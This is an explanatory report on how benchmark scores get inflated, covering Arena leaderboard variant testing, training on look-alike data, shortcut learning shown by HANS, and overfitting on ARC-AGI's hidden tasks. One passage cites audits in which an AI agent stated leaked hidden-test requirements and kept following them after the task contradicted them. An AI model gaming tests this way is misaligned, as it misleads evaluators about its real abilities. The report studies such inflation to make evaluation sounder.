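Here β is the logarithm of a model's strength, and γ measures how much voters favor features such as length and formatting. The adjusted ranking uses β alone, so a model gets no credit for the average appeal of those features.

With style control, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, a small drop compared with the difference between the two versions. The adjustment therefore probably didn't account for much of what voters liked. They may have liked its tone, or its answers may have been better. However, the ranks exaggerate the difference between the versions because many models had nearly equal scores. Style control can also correct too much, because when a longer answer is better for explaining more, the adjustment removes some of the credit it deserves.

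### Arena's reply and the rules in 2026

Arena disputes several of the findings in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It denies secretly favoring large companies, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. By its own count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy wasn't clear about this.

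The sharpest disagreement is over how much a company gains by testing many variants and releasing the best. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena says the size of the effect depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive.

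A rough calculation supports Arena's point about luck. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high by chance. New votes would correct that error, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of a variant whose style voters prefer, because the new voters would prefer it too. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of one Cohere model, both strong by the company's internal measures, which scored 1097 and 1059. The margins of error overlap slightly, but at least part of the 38-point gap may be a lasting difference in appeal.

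Arena regards such a gain as a real improvement and says that private tests help developers find their best models. That is reasonable if a model is meant to please people like Arena's voters, but less convincing when buyers take the score as a measure of general quality. Willison notes, for example, that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to win votes.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private result and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does neither. It still allows multiple variants and gives their results privately to the developer. However, the score of a model tested before its release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that launches a model on Arena before its public release must also confirm in writing that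 the Arena and public versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

These rules address lucky scores and substitutions like Meta's, but they do little to prevent training for Arena. Under the same policy, Arena gives developers of unreleased models conversation data to help improve those models. Arena also has a commercial interest in good relations with these developers. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes Arena as a startup worth $1.7 billion.

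*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites the 2025 study to argue that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models handle long, consequential tasks. The point about long tasks is fair, since Arena's battles are mostly short chats. The claim about persuasiveness goes further than the evidence. Singh and colleagues found ways to inflate a score, but a model can also win votes by giving correct answers.

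### Deliberate targeting and accidental preparation

A model can be well prepared for a test even if its developer never aimed to do well on it. Arena users like to ask how many r's are in "strawberry", and people discuss the same puzzle all over the internet. A company that trains on web pages, or on conversations with its own customers, will pick up many of the same questions and preferences.

Unplanned practice can inflate a score as much as planned practice, so the developer's motive matters little to someone interpreting the score. It matters more to someone deciding which companies to trust, but outsiders can seldom establish it. They can compare a model's answers and scores, but they usually can't see its training data or the reasons behind it. A model's familiarity with a test's conventions, such as the signs of ARC data in Google's Gemini 3, could come from planned or unplanned practice.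 Singh and colleagues think companies probably exploit Arena data because so much depends on the rankings, but they have no direct evidence that any company has.

A company's choice of which results to advertise can also look like targeting. Baack and colleagues collected 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 2025, and 63.2 percent of them appeared in only one developer's announcements. Developers probably run more tests than they advertise, so a company could publish an impressive set of scores by leaving out the weak results, without training for any of the tests.

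The Llama 4 case is unusually clear because Meta disclosed that it had used an experimental version, Arena released the battles, and anyone could download the standard model for comparison. In January 2026, The Decoder reported an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

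## Does training on similar tasks raise hidden-test scores without raising the ability?

A developer who trains a model on tasks similar to those in a hidden test can expect a higher score on that test. Researchers have deliberately trained models this way and then tested them on other tasks to see whether the ability the test measures also improves. Most of these experiments use public benchmarks and fairly small models, with items left out of training serving as the hidden test.

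### Look-alike data compared with a leak

Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, trained models of several sizes on two kinds of extra material: a benchmark's own test items, and synthetic data that resembled the benchmark but didn't include the test set. They found that the synthetic data can inflate a benchmark score as much as the test items can.

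Their measure of inflation, the Inflation Score, compares the benchmark with a second set of items that requires the same capability:

Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

B is accuracy on the benchmark, and H is accuracy on the matched, held-out set. The subscript 1 marks a model trained with the extra data, and 0 marks a baseline trained without it. In the earlier word-problem example, the trained model scored 88 and 70 and unprepared models scored 80 and 68, so the Inflation Score is 18 − 12, or 6. If the extra data had raised both scores by 8 points, the Inflation Score would be 0, because the whole benchmark gain would have carried over to the held-out set.

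Thankaraj and colleagues also wrote Factory-GSM, which keeps the solution structure of each GSM8K problem but changes the story. A problem about a baker who sells half of 24 muffins and gives away 5 might become one about a plant that ships half of 24 brackets and scraps 5. The arithmetic is identical, so a model that had learned to reason through the problems should do about as well on both. Models trained on look-alike data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had learned shortcuts specific to the benchmark.

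However, some of the drop on Factory-GSM may reflect language models' usual sensitivity to small changes in a problem. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which introduces another set of GSM8K rewrites, cites many studies in which small changes of wording or an irrelevant sentence hurt language models' performance. Only the part of the drop that exceeds the baseline's is therefore evidence against the extra training.

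The experiment's relevance to hidden tests also depends on where its synthetic data came from. Secrecy would stop a developer from generating practice problems by rewriting the test items, but not from generating them from public samples of the same kind. The study's abstract rules out test items in the synthetic data, but not the possibility that the data was generated from them. If the held-out items come from the benchmark's own task distribution, a fresh hidden test would expose the inflation, but if they come from a different kind of task, the inflation is a transfer gap. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filters for copied items miss a serious problem, but weaker evidence about tests that developers have never seen.

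The team then audited 46 open-weight models and found patterns similar to those in the experiment. Such an audit can reveal suspicious gaps but can't establish their cause, because most developers don't publish their training data. For those who have the data, Thankaraj and colleagues tried a check based on gradients, the adjustments that an example would make to a model's internal weights. If a training example and a test item would push the weights in the same direction, the example probably prepares the model for that item. The check was better at finding specialized training data than the usual method of comparing texts by meaning, but it was still imperfect.

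### Training on one half of a test

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) simulated a hidden test more closely in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They randomly split a benchmark into two halves, trained a model on material derived from one half, and scored it on both. The half not used for training acts as a hidden test from the same task distribution.

The main model was Olmo 3 Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters and openly published training data. The three benchmarks were MuSR (reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks). For each benchmark, the researchers trained some copies of the model on exact duplicates of the items and others on semantic duplicates, which keep a problem's underlying logic but change its wording or story. They also tested each model on a related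 control benchmark. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions separate from the ARC-AGI tests.

| Benchmark | Unseen half, no training | Unseen half, exact duplicates of the other half | Unseen half, semantic duplicates of the other half | Control, no training | Control, semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.3% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3% | 28.3–29.8% |
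| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 43.4% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1% | 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |

Training on only 125 MuSR items raised accuracy on the unseen half by about 20 points. Accuracy on the practiced half was almost the same, even when the model had trained on exact copies of those items. A tester who compared the two halves would have found no gap that suggested memorization and might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

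Training on exact copies of MBPP items raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the practiced half but only 2.4 points on the unseen half, so a hidden test would have detected most of the inflation. Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the practiced half and 7.2 on the unseen half, so a hidden test would have detected very little.

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term shallow generalization for gains that reach new items on the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. On MuSR, they have strong evidence that gains reach new items, but their evidence that gains don't reach related benchmarks is poor, as they largely acknowledge. On True Detective, the control for MuSR, the model began at 28 percent, and guessing would give about 24. Scores on a test that hard could stay flat even if the model had become much better at easier mysteries. The control for ZebraLogic was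 science questions, which are unlikely to reveal better logic-puzzle skills, and no version of the semantic duplicates improved ZebraLogic scores anyway.

HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, was the only fair check of whether the training transferred, because no other control was both close in subject and easy enough to register an improvement. The HumanEval score rose by nearly 12 points, a little over two standard errors and more than the gain on MBPP itself, so the training did transfer. But MBPP and HumanEval both ask for short Python functions, so the result is evidence of a real skill at writing those and little evidence about larger programs.

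The training examples also included step-by-step solutions by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and gains on MuSR were larger when a better model wrote the solutions. Olmo may have learned a sound method for solving such mysteries. Training on ordinary texts that shared the topics of MuSR items but not their logic made almost no difference.

In a second experiment, the researchers used a more realistic rate of duplicates. They had searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1 percent of its pretraining text for semantic duplicates of benchmark items. For an average MBPP problem, about 40 percent of the closest-matching 0.1 percent of examples were duplicates, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 examples. They mixed MuSR duplicates into general training data at that rate per item. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than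 their counterparts trained on clean data. Part of the difference for Olmo arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent between the fifth and tenth passes. The two Qwen models, from Alibaba, give clearer evidence because their clean versions improved and the contaminated ones still scored higher.

The search found duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 76 percent of the Codeforces problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicate pairs. But the definition of a duplicate is broad and includes a training example that supplies the insight needed for a test problem. Much of what a programming textbook teaches would count, and many people would call learning from such examples studying. A newly written hidden problem about flattening a nested list would already have duplicates in the training data.

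Training on a large number of practice examples can raise scores more than leaked test items do. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared three ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged its scores on six reasoning benchmarks, most of them in mathematics. The model averaged 42.5 percent after training on 15,000 clean examples (ones without test items), 53.3 percent after training on a set of similar size that included three copies of every test item, and 61.2 percent after training on 1.2 million clean examples. The experiment didn't include other kinds of tasks, but a gain of almost 19 points from clean examples alone is hard to attribute to recall of the test items.

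### Why newer models looked better

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, asked how much of the apparent progress between real models came from this kind of practice. They studied 56 base models, which have been trained on text but not yet trained to be assistants, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Practices such as adding instruction data or reshaping text into questions and answers began to appear in reports on models from late 2023 onward, so the researchers divided the models at November 2023.

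More computing power usually means a better model, so a fair comparison has to hold it constant. They fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. α measures how quickly accuracy rises with computing power. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones trained with the same computing power. The difference was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

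The team then trained every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models led by half a point on each benchmark, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models had gained far more from the practice, as you would expect if the newer ones had already done a lot of similar training.

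Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the effect using only older models, by training copies of them on the practice material. The trained copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When they then trained both sets of models on the same material, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

The most informative experiment changed how models gave their answers. In the multiple-choice format, a model picks one of four labeled options, while in the cloze format, the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, normally use the cloze format, and the newer models had no meaningful lead on them. After the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When the team switched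 MMLU from multiple choice to cloze, the newer models' lead almost disappeared.

Memorization can't easily explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats. Newer models had become better at taking multiple-choice tests, which raised their scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, even though they didn't know more. Hidden MMLU questions in the usual multiple-choice format would have given them the same advantage.

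The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models did better mainly because they had more training on similar problems, and the evidence for that is good. But that training may still have improved their mathematical ability. If newer models had learned multistep arithmetic from thousands of math problems, then training older models on 600,000 math problems would teach them the same skill, and the newer models' lead would disappear, as it did. The GSM8K experiment had no check equivalent to the change of format on MMLU, which separated knowledge from test-taking.

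After the correction, models trained with more computing power still scored higher, and scores tracked computing power more closely than before. The best scores at a given amount of computing power had improved since November 2023, but only by about a sixth as much as in the uncorrected results. Newer models also tended to reach the same score with fewer parameters, which makes them cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, closely matched Llama 2 70B.

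Test scores can understate what a model knows as well as overstate it. Every model in the Pythia family, whose training data probably contained little test-like material, did no better than chance at first. After practice, the family's scores followed much the same trend as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. On MMLU, 64,000 practice examples lowered the size at which models begin to beat guessing from about 7 billion parameters to about 400 million.

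Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training models for the test task to the altitude training some runners did before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which prepared them better for the thin air. The organizers of later Games didn't ban altitude training, and it became standard. The researchers think banning training for the test task would be equally futile, since outsiders can't reliably detect it, so they recommend giving every model the same preparation before the test.

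### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on a larger scale. They tested 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples. Before each test, they fine-tuned the model on that benchmark's training examples.

They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

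τ = (pairs of models ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The average τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76 percent of the time before the training and 88 percent after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two math benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

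After equal preparation, a single underlying factor accounted for 86 percent of the variation in scores. Zhang and colleagues call what they measure a model's potential. For base models, they could predict it fairly well from how accurately a model predicted text before the extra training. The agreement among scores is therefore probably not just a product of the fine-tuning.

The method needs suitable training examples, and many benchmarks have none. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, get around this by letting a model practice on the test questions without the answers. Their method has two stages:

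1. The model attempts one question with a known answer many times, and reinforcement learning rewards correct attempts. This teaches it the format.
2. The model answers each of the other test questions 32 times. The most common answer counts as correct, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that gave it.

The second stage works because a model can learn from its own most common answer if it gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. But unanimous answers always earn the reward, even when they are wrong. When the researchers skipped the first stage on a benchmark of hospital cases, one model learned to give appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93 percent of its responses.

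Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several models that other teams had made by training it further in mathematical reasoning. In published results, those models beat the original by an average of 27 points. The difference nearly disappeared once all the models had gone through the two-stage practice. In an example with a small Llama model, the practice raised the base version's accuracy on 500 competition problems from 0.6 to 40.5 percent and cut a specialized version's lead from 49 points to 6.

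When models trained on 250 of the 500 test problems, they did almost as well on the other 250, so the gains didn't depend on having seen the questions. However, the scores before training came from other teams' papers and the scores after it came from Wang and Heckel's own runs, so differences in testing conditions could explain some of the change in the gaps.

They suggest that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. The practice may instead have taught the base model what competing models had already learned. A model that goes from 0.6 percent to 40.5 percent with help from one answer must have had most of the necessary mathematics beforehand, but for smaller changes the two explanations are hard to separate. Familiarity with the questions doesn't explain everything, because models trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent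 lead after every model had practiced.

The method also raised medical scores on the hospital cases, where Google's smallest Gemma model went from 21.9 percent, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3 percent. Two small Qwen models reached roughly the accuracy of human doctors. In a trial on GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for conventional fine-tuning. It doesn't suit programming tasks, because correct programs rarely look alike, so a majority vote can't pick them out.

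All these corrections equalize familiarity with a test's format, instructions and typical questions. That makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show that the test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a tester trains two models on the same 100,000 word problems, and they then score 92 and 86 on the hidden ones. The 6-point difference can't come from one developer supplying more word problems than the other. But both models may be relying on the fact that every number in a problem is needed, and neither has tried to write a proof. The shared training has made the inflation in their scores more equal, but it may also have increased it.

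Agreement between benchmarks is better evidence of validity, because a score that predicts performance on 23 other tests reflects more than the quirks of a single test. But most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they could share weaknesses. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a factor that separates models of such different sizes may not separate two leading models.

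A model's high potential is useful mainly to people who plan to fine-tune it, since people who use it as released care about how well it works now. Testers also need to be able to train the model. With a leading commercial model, they would have to rely on whatever training the company offers, and to use Wang and Heckel's method they would have to give the company the hidden questions to train the model on.

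### A familiar test that missed a failure

An older experiment shows how a model can do well on unseen items for a reason that has little to do with the ability being tested. In natural language inference, a system decides whether one sentence makes another true. The standard benchmark for this task in the late 2010s, MNLI, had separate training and test items.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were relying on overlapping words. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right just by noticing that all the words in the second sentence appear in the first. It would then wrongly infer the same thing from "The actor was paid by the judge".

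MNLI's training set did little to teach models not to rely on word overlap. Word overlap led to the right answer in 2,158 examples and the wrong one in only 261. Half of those 261 contained a negation such as "not", so a model could handle them with another crude rule.

The researchers therefore built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. Word overlap or one of two related cues gives the right answer in half of the pairs and the wrong answer in the other half. The researchers used simple vocabulary and chose verbs that appear often enough in MNLI for models to have learned how they work.

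They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, Google's leading language model at the time. All four did well on MNLI's test items. On HANS, they were nearly perfect when the cues pointed to the right answer, but mostly scored below 10 percent when the cues pointed to the wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. BERT did somewhat better than the others on a few sentence types, but it scored 0 on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

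Keeping MNLI's test items secret would have changed nothing, since the models had not trained on them. The test items came from the same distribution as the training examples, and word overlap predicted the correct label nearly as reliably in the test items as in the training examples.

The models that failed on HANS may still have had some of the ability. Other research had found that BERT could match subjects with verbs, which requires some grasp of sentence structure. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, the models failed less severely. That improvement is open to the same doubt as the original MNLI score, because a model might learn how HANS works without learning much grammar.

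Later models and training methods reduced the problem. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reported a method that substantially improved accuracy on pairs where two of the cues mislead. The method also lowered accuracy on some pairs where word overlap gives the right answer, possibly because the model had stopped using the shortcut. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) still used HANS to examine a model with 530 billion parameters. A leading model in 2026 is unlikely to get sentences this simple wrong, so HANS is now mainly useful as an example of how a good score can mislead.

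### Telling a shortcut from a narrow skill

A model with a shortcut gets the right answer only as long as some accidental feature of the test holds. A model with a narrow skill solves the problems properly but can't do much else. Either one raises the score on hidden items. They lead to different results on other problems, as in this example of a model that has trained on word problems in which every number is needed:

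| Problems given after training | If it learned a shortcut | If it learned a narrow skill | If it gained broad ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | Better | Better | Better |
| Similar problems with one unnecessary number | No better, or worse | Better | Better |
| Finding the mistake in a proof | No better | No better | Better |

The most direct way to detect a suspected shortcut is to use items on which it gives the wrong answer, like those in HANS. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits that did something similar with an AI agent. In 23 percent of its attempts, the agent stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it. It kept following them even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them, which someone who understood the task would not do. That case involved leaked test content, but the same check would work on habits learned from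 similar tasks.

A tester has to guess what a shortcut might be before checking for it. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, by the researcher shash42, recommends thinking through every way to raise a benchmark's score, on the grounds that developers and models will eventually find the easiest one. A tester can look for some shortcuts mechanically, for example by giving a model the answer options without the question. If the model still scores well above chance, the options contain clues to the answers.

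A tester can find out how far a skill extends by holding back whole kinds of problem from training. *VeRA* (2026), which turns benchmark problems into programs that generate new versions, recommends recording which families of problem a model has trained on. New versions from a familiar family test whether the model can repeat a known computation, while problems from an unfamiliar family test whether it can work out a new one. How much scores drop on new versions can depend heavily on difficulty. New versions of the easier GSM8K problems lowered the scores of only one of 16 models, but new versions of 2024 AIME problems lowered MiniMax M2's score by 29 points, twice the average loss.

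*ConStat* (2024) defines contamination by such comparisons. It counts a score as contaminated if the performance doesn't carry over to reworded items, new items from the same distribution, or other benchmarks for the same task, whatever the training data contained. This avoids having to inspect the data, but it puts a model that memorized answers in the same category as one that learned a narrow skill well. The difference would matter to a hospital buying software for a single job.

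The half-benchmark experiment could show whether training on MuSR raises the ability or only the score, if it used a better control. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a related benchmark on which the model already scores well above chance. If a model trained on MuSR also improved on mysteries written by other people in another style, it would have learned something about solving mysteries. If it improved only on new MuSR stories, the next step would be to write stories in which the clues that usually identify the culprit point to an innocent person.

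## What happened on ARC-AGI, where the deciding tasks were secret?

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that practicing for them would help little. Every task follows a different rule, and the official scores come from tasks that ARC Prize has never published. Even so, programs that can only solve ARC puzzles have earned high scores, and the organizers came to believe that commercial models had overfitted to the test without seeing any of its secret tasks.

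### Puzzles meant to be new

A task in the first two versions consists of colored grids up to 30 cells wide and 30 high. The test taker sees a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The rule might be to delete everything except the largest shape, or to let the colored blocks fall to the bottom. The test taker then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce its output with every cell correct.

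The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only concepts children have by about age four, such as what an object is and how to count a few of them. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task. But *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the puzzles, reports that the average person who took the test scored only 60 percent.

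ARC-AGI-2 has public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public evaluation set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models and keeps the private set for the final ranking of a yearly Kaggle contest, where entrants' programs run without internet access.

eWeek reported that ARC Prize calibrated the evaluation sets to be independent and identically distributed, which makes scores on them directly comparable. The calibration also means that anyone who studies the public tasks is studying a fair sample of the secret ones.

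### What the specialists achieved

The winning program in the first Kaggle contest, in 2020, searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20 percent of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. In the 2024 contest, the best score rose to 53.5 percent with the help of test-time training, in which a program trains its network on a puzzle's example pairs before answering.

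The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, NVIDIA's NVARC team, scored 24.03 percent on the private set at about 20 cents per task. NVARC combined test-time training with large amounts of synthetic data. Vahdati and colleagues report that the winning entries needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach that score.

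Generating synthetic puzzles, one of NVARC's two methods, is training on the test task. The other, test-time training, is closer to what Chollet wanted to measure, because the program learns something from a puzzle it has just been given. NVARC's 24 percent score doesn't show how much each method contributed.

The contest's top paper award went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises a draft answer. It has 7 million parameters, compared with NVARC's 4 billion, and was trained only on puzzles of this kind, with no pretraining on text or pictures from the internet. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues call these figures "test accuracy" without saying which set they come from. An 8 percent score would have taken fourth place in the contest's private ranking, and Jolicoeur-Martineau isn't among the top five,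 so the scores probably come from the public evaluation sets. That makes them hard to compare with NVARC's.

An even smaller program, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It starts from random settings each time and looks for the most compact description of the example pairs. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes each on one consumer graphics card, and scored 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Some of the test can therefore be solved without training on other puzzles, though the network's design includes a good deal of knowledge about grids.

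*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, from the technology company Cognizant (September 2026), describes a 75-million-parameter model trained from scratch on ARC data alone. The model solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, which is in the range of much larger reasoning models, and it scored about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-1, training and testing together took a little over four hours on a single chip.

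You could reasonably expect a person who scored 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 to be good at other unfamiliar puzzles, but not Cognizant's model, which has never learned to read a sentence or add two numbers written in words. The model does solve the puzzles, but its score is not evidence of general ability. A chatbot that scored 76 percent without practicing on such puzzles would be much more impressive.

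The specialists have since beaten ARC-AGI-2 too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent on the private set in this year's contest. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent, competing for the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian nonprofit. According to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the system ran offline on open-source AI.

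A rise from 24 to 91 percent in one year is far too large to be luck, since a score of 91 percent on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Leaked tasks are also an unlikely explanation, given how the contest is run. Part of the rise probably comes from contestants having better models to build on. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of official scores, shows that by August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which is about the size that contestants can run, had scored 42.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The contest score doesn't show how much of the rest comes from a broader ability to find rules and how much comes from skill at this one format.

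### Overfitting without a leak

Commercial models improved quickly too. In December 2025 the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5 percent.

ARC Prize (2025) had already warned, under the heading "Overfitting on Knowledge", that some of the progress might be misleading. Keeping a test set private prevents models from memorizing it, but reasoning models can also solve tasks somewhat different from those they trained on. If the public and private sets are very similar, a model trained on a great deal of public material may already know enough to solve the private tasks with little reasoning. The generate-and-verify loop described earlier would make the model's knowledge cover the private tasks even more thoroughly.

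The organizers' evidence comes from their test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. They give models each grid as rows of digits, and their prompt mentions neither ARC nor colors. Gemini's written reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors that ARC's own displays use for those digits. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are represented well enough in the model for it to recognize the format from the digits alone.

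That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that the score was inflated. ARC's public tasks have been online since 2019, and so have many papers and programs that draw them in the standard colors. Any model trained on the web could have learned the color code without practicing any puzzles. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't help a model find a puzzle's rule. The published evidence is a short excerpt from one company's model, and the organizers admit that they can't measure how much the overfitting raised scores.

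Public and private scores can't reveal this kind of practice, but comparing scores on the two versions of the test might. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of 2 to 3 between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 for every type of system, and they interpret this as a basic weakness in combining several rules. But ARC Prize made the second version harder on purpose, and people needed about ten times as long per task, so the added difficulty could explain much of the fall.

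The fall has since almost disappeared for the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The models may have become better reasoners, or their developers may have moved on to training them on harder puzzles in the same format. Vahdati and colleagues say they can't separate these two explanations for larger models' higher scores.

### Games without instructions

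ARC Prize responded by changing both the kind of task and how the public and secret sets relate. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colors and can use at most five action keys, an undo key and clicks on cells. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. AI models are told little more in their prompt than that they are playing a game and should try to win.

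The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't matter. Each has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and anything that resembled an existing game. To check that two of their own games were different enough, they looked for a single program that could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If one existed, the games were probably too alike. They kept a game only if at least two out of ten members of the public could finish it the first time they saw it.

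Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private, for the Kaggle contest. By contrast, ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The hidden games also differ from the public ones by design. They are harder, and their mechanics (the rules by which things in the game move and interact) overlap little with those in the public games. A developer who made a million variations on the public games would still miss much of what is on the test.

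Scores depend on how many actions a model takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If a typical person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1 percent for that level. Scores are capped slightly above the human standard, and later levels count for more. A model that finished every level but took twice as many actions as people would score only 25 percent, so the score is not the share of games a model can win.

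ARC Prize distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting is preparing for particular games that the developer has seen. To show how easy this is, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. Domain-specific overfitting is preparing for this general kind of game, either by training on similar games or by using a specialized harness (the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory and tools).

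An early trial showed how narrow a specialized harness can be. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 while looking at three public games. It raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0 on yet another. Both results were hand-picked, but they led ARC Prize to bar custom harnesses from its official leaderboard. The ban doesn't prevent look-alike training, which changes the model itself, and the organizers promise to discount gains from it only "to the extent possible".

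### From below 1 percent to 100

The best official score at launch was 0.5 percent. These are later results, all from 2026:

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
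| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. (ARC Prize's results table doesn't name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7 percent, but its figures for the other recent models match their scores with the provider's harness.)

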